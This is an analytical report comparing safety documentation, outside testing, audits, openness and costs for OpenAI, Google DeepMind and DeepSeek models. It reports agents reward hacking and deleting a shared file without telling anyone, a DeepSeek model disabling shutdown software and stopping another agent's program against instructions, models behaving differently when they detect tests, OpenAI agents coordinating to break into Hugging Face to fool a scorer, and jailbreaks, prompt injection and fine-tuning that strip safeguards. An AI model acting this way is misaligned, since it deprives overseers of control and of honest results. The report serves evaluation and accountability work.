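OpenAI has also published safety documentation late. In April 2025, it promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release" and gave GPT-4o and deep research as examples. But it had released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the model's system card in August, 87 days later. The card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, came about three weeks after the tool's release. The day before making the promise, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Companies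 decide for themselves which models count as frontier, so checking their records means looking for releases that fall outside the promise as well as late reports.

DeepSeek has now made a broader promise. According to 程, it will publish a model card with every general-purpose model. Together, the cards and technical reports will describe the training data, confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under its policy, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for release. V4.1 Pro, if it comes next, would be a good first test. The promise will have achieved very little if that model's card only confirms that the assessment took place and states that the risk was acceptable.

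### Counting safety results in China

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the findings from Reuters. Only 31 models, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that the researchers could match to that specific model. Nine, or 1.1 percent of all the models, had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety information but no such result.

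China Economic Review gives no separate figure for DeepSeek, and dividing the total among the nine companies would be meaningless. DeepSeek's own list of announcements helps show what a fair count might look like. It has 20 entries between July 2024 and November 2026, of which 16 announce models and four are about the app or the API. Only seven of the 16 are full releases of a new model or series. The other nine are dated updates, previews or experimental versions.

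SemiAnalysis counted an average of about 95 releases per company, so its total probably includes many small variants, such as the same model in several sizes. If a company publishes a full safety report on its flagship and then releases nine compressed copies without one, its reporting rate is 10 percent across all releases and 100 percent across flagships, and neither figure describes the company well.

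Minor releases can still affect safety. An update may make a model much better at programming, and therefore at hacking, even if only the date in its name changes. Further training can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. With open weights, every variant stays in circulation, and an attacker will choose the least protected one. A fairer rule would require new tests whenever a release adds an ability, improves a dangerous one or changes the safeguards. For other releases, a sentence stating which earlier results apply and why would be enough.

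Coverage would probably still be low under a more generous rule. If only one in ten of the 857 releases warranted its own report, about 86 would, and the nine results available by launch would cover roughly a tenth of those. But the count includes only Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google have also released small models with little or no safety documentation, and without the same count for them, the 3.6 percent figure can't show how far behind DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors are. It also doesn't measure how much testing the Chinese companies did in private.

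### Answers to the safety documentation questions

| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a safety framework? | **Specific.** The Preparedness Framework gives tracked abilities, two thresholds and the action at each. A measurable standard for how well safeguards must work is missing. | **Specific.** Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework gives critical levels and responses. The name of the final decision-maker is missing. | **Specific.** The policy of 3 December 2026 gives four risks, three tiers and the action at each. Numerical red lines are missing. |
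| Was there a model report at launch? | **Partial.** OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating at launch. A report on GPT-6.2 Astra is missing. | **Partial.** Gemini 3 Pro had a model card on launch day. A report on Gemini 4 Carbon is missing. | **Partial.** DeepSeek published technical details of V4.1 Flash. Risk results are missing. |
| Which outsiders tested the model before release? | **Partial.** OpenAI named several testers for GPT-5. Names for GPT-6.2 Astra are missing. | **Partial.** Google named four testers for Gemini 3 Pro. Names for Gemini 4 Carbon are missing. | **Nothing found.** Concordia AI's assessment covers V4 Pro, not V4.1 Flash, and appeared after release. |

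## Checking company documents with outside tests and audits

Outsiders can check some of a company's claims by running its models, but claims about what its staff did usually need internal records. Even a simple test of refusals has limits. If a model refuses all 500 dangerous requests in a test, a standard statistical rule puts its true failure rate at anywhere up to about 0.6 percent, which could mean 6,000 failures in a million similar requests. The result also applies only to the model version and product tested, and to the kinds of request the tester thought of.

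| Claim in a company document | What prompting the model can show | What company records can show |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Whether it refuses a sample of them | Whether the company's own tests went worse than it reported |
| The company tested the model before release | Nothing | Test logs and their dates |
| A committee approved the release | Nothing | Minutes, and interviews with members |
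| The training data left out a certain book | Sometimes that the claim is false | The list of data the company used |

### Refusing harmful requests

On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold when users try to get around them. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political slant, where people disagree about the right response, so it can't show how DeepSeek's models treat subjects that China censors.

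The test includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. The final score averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. If refusals counted double, for example, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, while one that refused 90 percent of the harmful requests and answered 90 percent of the harmless ones would score 90.

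Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models on its own machines, without separate safety filters. It wants to imitate a determined attacker, and one who downloads DeepSeek's weights would have no filters to get past. As a result, a score for GPT-6.2 Astra reflects the model plus OpenAI's filters, while a score for V4.1 Flash reflects the model alone. A bank that uses DeepSeek's API may therefore be better protected than the index suggests. When Concordia AI tested V4 Pro for DeepSeek, adding guardrails improved the model's resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk.

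The index covered 56 models at launch, and Artificial Analysis updates the results on a live leaderboard.

Artificial Analysis developed the underlying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and about two dozen other organisations supported the work. These partners also helped choose which harms to test first. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and releases its own models. Their influence is probably harmless while the index covers only subjects like chemical weapons. It will matter more if the index expands, as planned, into areas where companies disagree about what counts as a good answer.

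### Cheating on ordinary tasks

A model that refuses every dangerous request can still be unsafe to leave alone with a company's files. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety company, also launched on 1 December and includes tests of how agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) behave while working for users. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are good.

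One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system through a shortcut without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

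| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The misuse columns give the chance that a single attempt gets help the model should refuse, and the last column gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, known as reward hacking. The Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent for reward hacking, and Google's earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 percent, the worst result Faisal reports. Google did much better on indirect prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads, with its newest Gemini models among the strongest.

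Neither Faisal nor InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a figure for DeepSeek. Four open-weight models scored between 16.6 and 44.1 percent for reward hacking, and InternetUA names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as developers of such models. DeepSeek may fall outside this range, because these companies train their models separately.

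Small differences in the table mean little. One model from Anthropic, another American developer, scored 4.1 percent for reward hacking, but the margin of error ran from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The test is too small to show that Astra cheats less than Sol, but the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too wide to be due to chance.

The misuse figures also understate the risk from attackers who try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2.9 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 77 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

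Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Faisal quotes him on the results, which put an OpenAI model first, but identifies him only as Gray Swan's co-founder. Nothing suggests that his position affected the scores, and Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so others can check them for anomalies. It would still be useful for a tester with no tie to OpenAI to repeat the reward-hacking test.

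### US government tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models, including R1, with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common method of getting past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow planted instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

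Those are very large gaps, but DeepSeek has since replaced all three models. CAISI published another evaluation in May 2026, so anyone citing "the US government's findings" about DeepSeek should give the model and the date. The 2025 evaluation included no Gemini models, so it can't be used to rank the three companies.

The US government also has an interest in the outcome, because it sees Chinese AI as a rival to American AI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the 2025 results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements may still be accurate, and anyone can download the same DeepSeek weights and repeat them. Newer government tests may be harder to check. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

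### Fangcun AI's tests of V4.1 Flash

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested the October version of V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek's latest model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the group ran 34 evaluations of whether an agent would exceed a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

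The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several scenarios, including ones where it had an incentive to use blackmail or access to dangerous tools. It handled shutdown much less consistently. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. That figure fell to 2 percent when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that program.

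The drop from 39 to 2 percent is useful to businesses, because an explicit instruction to allow shutdown is easy to add. It is less reassuring about the model itself, since people often forget to write down what they take for granted.

Concordia AI found similar behaviour in V4 Pro, which rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. The two testers used different models and conditions, so the closeness of 39 and 40 percent is probably a coincidence. But two groups finding the same weakness is better evidence than either result alone. Such behaviour is not unique to DeepSeek. A British evaluation found OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions online, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

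Fangcun said DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access. It used the public API between 4 and 25 October. The October version came out only on the 17th, so the earlier runs were presumably of the older models it used for comparison. In November, however, Fangcun helped Tencent test a model before release, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. Fangcun may therefore have some interest in staying on good terms with the industry.

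DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's assessment, but it agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the findings and gave up any right to review or block them. A paid assessment on those terms is less worrying than a free test whose results the company can keep private.

### When a model recognises a test

Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. Testers can sometimes see this in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, for example in a comment that a scenario looks artificial. Concordia AI often saw the same behaviour in V4 Pro, especially on two well-known benchmarks, one of which measures resistance to shutdown.

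A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can get better safety results than a model that is safer in real use. Suppose model A recognises nine tests in ten and misbehaves in only 2 percent of those, but misbehaves in 20 percent of real tasks and unrecognised tests. Its overall misbehaviour rate in testing would be 3.8 percent. Model B never recognises tests and misbehaves in 10 percent of both tests and real tasks. The published results would make A look much safer, although it would misbehave twice as often as B in real use.

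Recognising a test can also make a model's results look too bad. A model that takes a scenario for a game or a piece of fiction may do things in it that it wouldn't do in a real office. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by adding a few points to every score. They would need to know how often each model recognises tests and how much its behaviour then changes. That change is very hard to measure because testers would have to observe the model when it takes the task to be real.

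Models' ability to recognize tests weakens comparisons of the three companies, even where a tester reports it for only one of them. DeepSeek's models show users their full reasoning, whereas OpenAI has usually given API customers only a summary. An outside tester could therefore spot signs of test recognition in V4.1 Flash and miss them in Astra. Astra's 0.8 percent for reward hacking may mean that it rarely cheats, or it may partly reflect an ability to detect when it is being tested.

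Private test questions help because they can't have been in a model's training data, but the model may still detect that a scenario is artificial. Records of real use would be better evidence, and the company has most of them for closed models.

### Who gets to test

Anyone with enough hardware can test DeepSeek's models without asking, and DeepSeek has no way to stop them. They can keep one version for years, run it as often as they like, remove its filters, or examine its internal calculations. According to Stan, the American research group FAR.AI ran its own stress test of V4 Pro and found the built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

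Unless the company invites them to do more, outsiders can only send requests to Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon and read the answers. The company can also change the model between two tests, close a tester's account or see which tests are running. Outsiders can download DeepSeek's models and run them themselves, which makes criticism of those models easier to produce. A longer list of published faults is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek's models are worse.

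OpenAI has begun to give outside evaluators more access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), the company announces on-site work by four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are to examine the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The terms cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and how disputes are settled. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised outside researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four groups are good choices but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

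Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because attackers could exploit them before they are fixed. But delaying a finding that the company broke its own rules mainly protects the company.

### What an auditor would see

An audit goes further than a test because the auditor examines the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as an outside party using non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. The auditor might examine a model's internals, its training, the computing power given to each project, and records of governance decisions, and might also interview staff.

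Such access could settle questions that public documents leave open. An auditor could read Google DeepMind's minutes to find out who makes the final decision on a release. DeepSeek's internal records should show how far below its red lines the company thinks a model is. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover models used inside the company, since harm can occur before any release. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is a clear example, and no test of a public model could have predicted it.

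Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly facts about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
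| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Readers should therefore be wary of the word "audited" on its own. At AAL-1, a company could show an auditor only its best-run project, and the auditor might have no way of knowing. Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, an audit of V4 Pro's API should have lapsed when DeepSeek redirected the traffic to V4.1 Flash.

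Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems or might sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in demand for such work. Their central argument doesn't depend on that interest, because non-public evidence has changed outsiders' conclusions at least twice.

### Two cases where private evidence changed the picture

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such damage. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

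Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it left out of the published report. After seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who had read only the published report would probably have rated the monitoring too highly.

The other case involves OpenAI, which said in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a hacking test. METR then spent six days on OpenAI's premises reading transcripts of what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. This is more troubling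 than a few models looking for test answers, because agents that coordinate can do things no single agent could.

METR's investigation also shows how much an outside review depends on what the company allows. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. After METR noted that its set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and supplied more. OpenAI also decided which dates METR could examine, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. METR therefore can't say whether OpenAI's safety committee heard about the earlier warning signs.

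Private evidence led to a less favourable assessment in both cases, but two cases aren't enough to assume that it always would. They do show that a confident judgement about monitoring or internal controls could easily be wrong if it is based only on public documents.

### Cost and independence

The direct cost of an audit is probably small for companies of this size. METR charged no fee for its Hugging Face investigation and used free API credits worth about $400,000 at roughly customer prices. A full audit would take longer and cover more. Staff would have to assemble records and sit for interviews, and a release might have to wait for the result.

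Companies are likely to worry more about secrecy and embarrassment. An auditor who sees training methods could leak them, and a written finding of poor safeguards could be cited in a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, and only on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board could get the full report and the public a redacted version. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors on similar terms.

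The harder problem is keeping auditors independent. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about the science of these tests and the independence of the people who run them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises a standard drawn up by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testers. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it can't address an evaluator's wish to be invited back. Even unpaid evaluators have this incentive, because they need access that the company can withhold next time.

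METR's record is some evidence that evaluators can resist this pressure, since it bluntly criticised Anthropic's report while depending on Anthropic for the material. But a company that wanted a gentler review could choose another evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to make that harder. They also propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that can revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

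## Openness and access

Anyone can inspect V4.1 Flash without DeepSeek's permission, whereas an auditor needs a company's permission to inspect the company itself. DeepSeek (2026) released the October version for download on Hugging Face and ModelScope when it added the model to its app and API. What people can do with the download depends on which other parts of the model come with it, what the licence allows and what hardware they have.

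### The parts of a model

Inference code loads a model's weights and produces replies, while training code creates the weights from the training data. A developer can also release the training data, documentation of the model's design and limits, and a licence that sets out what people may do with the released material.

With the weights and inference code, a hospital could run a model on its own machines and train it further on its own records. It would also need the training code and data to rebuild the model from scratch or trace an odd answer to its source.

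| Part | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenAI gpt-oss | Google Gemma 4 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licence | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Terms of service only |
| Inference code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complete training code | No | No | No | No |
| Training data | No | No | No | No |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that let anyone use, change, share and sell the material. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to relevant patents, which can matter to companies. Neither licence lists forbidden uses. Google's terms for Gemma 3 did, and anyone who passed that model on had to impose the same limits. Google dropped those terms when it adopted Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes DeepSeek's continued use of MIT as notable because other developers' licences seem to be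 getting more restrictive.

DeepSeek has also released more of its inference code than a user needs. In October it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its own models. Brand and Lambert say leading laboratories normally keep such tools private, and they expect other hosting companies to adopt DeepInfer quickly. It should make V4.1 Flash cheaper to run, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek trained the model.

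### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, change it and share it. The developer therefore has to provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". This can be a description of the training data instead of the data itself, but it must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must also list the public datasets and where to get them.

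V4.1 Flash meets the requirements for parameters and for the licence, since the MIT licence allows all four freedoms. It meets only half of the code requirement, because DeepSeek has published code for running the model but not the complete code for training it. It fails the data information requirement because DeepSeek doesn't name its data sources. So V4.1 Flash has open weights but is not open source AI, although DeepSeek announced the download in October under the heading "Open-source release".

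The gpt-oss models pass and fail at the same points. OpenAI describes their post-training as similar to that of o4-mini, one of its closed models, with supervised examples followed by a large amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward). A researcher can learn from this what kind of process OpenAI used, but couldn't repeat it without the code and the examples. Gemma 4 also fails, because Google describes its training data only in general terms. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon fail at the start because nobody outside the companies can download their parameters.

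The definition is demanding, but several existing models passed when the Open Source Initiative tested it, including Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and T5, which Google released in 2019. T5 is tiny by current standards, and its developers had less to fear from competitors and copyright lawsuits than developers do today. Some free-software advocates think the definition is too lenient because it doesn't require the data itself.

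The definition therefore gives the same result for each company's best open model. The companies differ much more in which of their models they release.

### Flagships and smaller models

All three companies release the weights of some models, but only DeepSeek releases the weights of its flagship.

OpenAI's downloadable models, which date from August 2025, are also much older and smaller than its flagship. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters. Greg Brockman called them "complementary to the other products that we release", according to Fortune (2025). That description is fair, since OpenAI sells its best model as a service and gives away a lesser one. Google does much the same, selling access to Gemini and giving away Gemma.

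DeepSeek's position could change as well. DeepSeek (2026) calls V4.1 Flash the smallest model in its new family, so the larger V4.1 Pro will be a better test of DeepSeek's openness. Under the policy it published on 3 December, the company could withhold V4.1 Pro's weights if the model matched the leading closed models and came too close to a red line.

### What the same work costs

The companies charge developers by the token, with separate prices for input (the text sent to the model) and output (the text it generates). Input costs less if it is cached, meaning the service has recently processed the same text and kept the result.

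A search found no list price for GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini 4 model, so the flagships' prices can't be compared exactly. The nearest substitutes are Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller Google model, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash holds until 31 December 2026.

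V4 Pro belongs in the comparison too, because it may still be on sale. DeepSeek announced in September that it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, but Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company that writes about running the model, reports that DeepSeek reversed the plan before it took effect. If so, customers never lost V4 Pro, contrary to what some examples in earlier sections assume. DeepSeek still gave them only four days' notice of the planned change.

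Suppose a shop's help desk sends 100,000 customer questions a month to a model. Each request has 5,000 input tokens, 4,000 of which are the same product list and returns policy every time, and each answer has 500 tokens. That makes 500 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens a month. The table gives prices per million tokens and the monthly bill, first without caching and then with the repeated 4,000 tokens cached.

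| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Monthly bill | Bill with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $7,500 | $3,900 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $1,500 | $780 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | Not compared | $3.75 | $563 | Not compared |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | $429 | $174 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $105 | $46 |

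The cached prices for GPT-6 Astra and Sol come from an OpenAI rate table, and those for V4 Pro come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, which predates V4.1 Flash. The bills exclude taxes and any charge for storing cached text.

DeepSeek doubles its prices during peak times, which match Beijing office hours: 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. A shop in New York open from nine to five would pay the off-peak price all day, and one in Berlin would pay the peak price for only the first two hours in winter. Even if all the requests came at peak times, the bill for V4.1 Flash would be $210 without caching.

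Without caching, GPT-6 Astra costs about 71 times as much as V4.1 Flash for this work, but Astra is for very hard tasks. A help desk would more likely use Sol, which costs about 14 times as much as V4.1 Flash. Mistakes could easily cancel out the savings from using V4.1 Flash instead of Sol. If V4.1 Flash got two more answers in every hundred wrong than Sol did, and each mistake cost a dollar of staff time, the extra mistakes would cost $2,000 a month, more than the $1,395 the shop would save.

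Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. They usually write out reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it as output. A shop should therefore compare each service's bill for a few hundred real questions instead of relying on list prices.

People who use the chat apps don't pay by the token. DeepSeek offers its current model in its free app. Google made Carbon available to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan, which cost $249.99 a month in the United States when Google introduced the plan in 2025.

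### The hardware for a downloaded model

The weights of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are free, but running them is expensive. The download is about 511 gigabytes, according to the guide from vLLM, a popular program for serving models. This is nearly twice the 276 gigabytes expected from the model's headline count of 552 billion parameters. Most of the difference comes from a separate lookup memory of 196 billion parameters, which DeepSeek leaves out of that count.

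The guide recommends at least 614 gigabytes of memory on the graphics chips, which a server with eight Nvidia H200s can provide. Four H200s are enough if the lookup memory is stored in the server's ordinary memory. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, renting four would cost $8,640 for a 30-day month. The help desk in the example would pay DeepSeek $105 for the same work. Renting would be cheaper only above about 8.2 million requests a month, or three per second, and only if the server could keep up.

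So most people who choose an open model for its price will still use a hosted service. They benefit from the open weights indirectly, because any hosting company can offer V4.1 Flash and undercut DeepSeek, whereas only OpenAI and its partners can sell Astra. Brand and Lambert cite estimates that DeepSeek keeps up to 90 percent of its token revenue after the cost of serving the model. The estimates come from a social media post and could be well off, but if they are roughly right, competitors could charge much less.

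Smaller models are far easier to run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Fortune. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, according to the software company Tessl, so a good laptop can run it offline. Weaker models like these may be more accessible than a flagship model for a doctor with confidential notes or a school with a poor internet connection.

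### Countries, ages and government bans

OpenAI and Google don't offer their models in mainland China, and OpenAI began blocking API requests from there in July 2024. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices soon afterwards. Any of these rules may have changed since.

The US Department of Homeland Security went further in October 2026. According to Brand and Lambert, its order bars both DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. A ban on the company alone would have let an agency buy V4.1 Flash from an American host, with no data going to China. Brand and Lambert think it is unclear whether the order also covers models that others have adapted from DeepSeek's or trained on their outputs. Nvidia's Nemotron models, for example, have relied heavily on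 DeepSeek's models in training.

China may restrict exports as well. In the same month, its commerce ministry proposed that companies get government approval before they share frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert consider the alarm overblown, because the draft provides for automatic approval of open source technologies. If the proposal becomes law, it would still give Beijing a procedure that it could tighten later.

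OpenAI's terms have required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18, while Google limits Carbon in Search to adults. A downloaded model has no age check or country limit unless the person who sets it up adds one, so a ban on DeepSeek's app does little to stop someone who already has the weights.

### Access for researchers

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered academics up to $1,000 in API credits, and Google has run a similar scheme for Gemini. $1,000 would pay for about 13,000 requests like the help desk's on GPT-6 Astra, or about 950,000 on V4.1 Flash. Many safety tests need tens of thousands of requests, so a grant of this size would cover at most a small study of OpenAI's strongest models.

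Credits also leave the company in control of access. In *Position*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often can't tell which version of a model they are testing or whether the public uses the same one.

Someone with the weights avoids both problems. The vLLM guide lists the September and October versions of V4.1 Flash and suggests using the older one to reproduce earlier results. A researcher who published a finding about the September version can therefore still check it. With a closed model, that is possible only while the company keeps the old version running. The main obstacle for researchers studying V4.1 Flash is the cost of the chips, which a university with a computing centre may already have.

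### Accessibility for disabled people

Buyers normally judge accessibility from a conformance report, in which the company marks whether its product supports each requirement of a published standard fully, partly or not at all. The usual standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) at level AA, the middle of three levels. American federal agencies must follow the Section 508 rules, and European public bodies use the EN 301 549 standard. Both build on WCAG.

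A chatbot's reply appears a few words at a time, so a screen reader may read out every fragment, or fail to detect the new text and stay silent. Ordinary web pages mostly don't have this problem. WCAG requires software to be able to announce status messages without moving the user's place on the page. A tester would also check whether someone can reach every button with the keyboard alone, whether the text has enough contrast, and whether a voice mode offers captions for deaf users.

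A conformance report is the company's own statement, so it needs a date, a product version and ideally a test by disabled users. It should also cover the product being assessed. Google publishes conformance reports for many of its products, but one for Gmail would not cover the Gemini app, and a good report on ChatGPT's website would not cover the phone app or Codex.

This comparison did not include a search for accessibility conformance reports or independent accessibility tests of ChatGPT, the Gemini app or DeepSeek's app, so the accessibility of all three remains an open question. The "nothing found" label is not used here because it would imply a search. A public body that needs an answer now can ask each company for its current report and have staff who use screen readers try the product before buying it.

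Open weights help a little here, because a charity could build its own interface for blind users around V4.1 Flash or gpt-oss and keep it working for years. It could build a similar interface on a closed model's API, but a change of model or price might break the service. Neither option replaces an accessible official app, which is what most people will use.

### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights want powerful models to be open to inspection and free from the control of a few companies. Open weights let outsiders test a model freely, and a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to another company. No supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. Competition between hosting companies also keeps prices down for people who don't download the model themselves.

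Tan and colleagues support openness but doubt that releasing weights alone achieves it. They call the downloadable file a "finished artifact", whereas traditional open source software provides the complete blueprint. They argue that without the data and the training methods, outsiders can't verify safety claims or fully explain a model's behaviour and can only observe its outputs. The last point goes too far, since people with the weights can also examine the model's internals. But they can't tell from the weights of V4.1 Flash what DeepSeek removed from the data or how it tested the model.

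The paper's other main objection is cost. Weights are useless without chips, engineers and a usable interface, so people who already have money benefit first. Tan and colleagues want governments and universities to run open models as public infrastructure, a little like libraries. The figures for V4.1 Flash support their objection about cost, although cheap commercial hosting already gives many people access without public money.

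Opponents of open weights mainly worry about misuse. A company that sells a model as a service can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts, but it cannot do this for copies that people run on their own computers. Further training can also cheaply remove the refusals built into a model. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish largely undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models with one graphics chip and less than $200. The developer also cannot recall a release, even after someone finds a dangerous flaw in it.

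The concern is most serious for models like Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model is rated Critical for cybersecurity because, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them without human direction, even where defences are good. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards before release. If it had published the weights, anyone could have run the model without the safeguards on OpenAI's servers.

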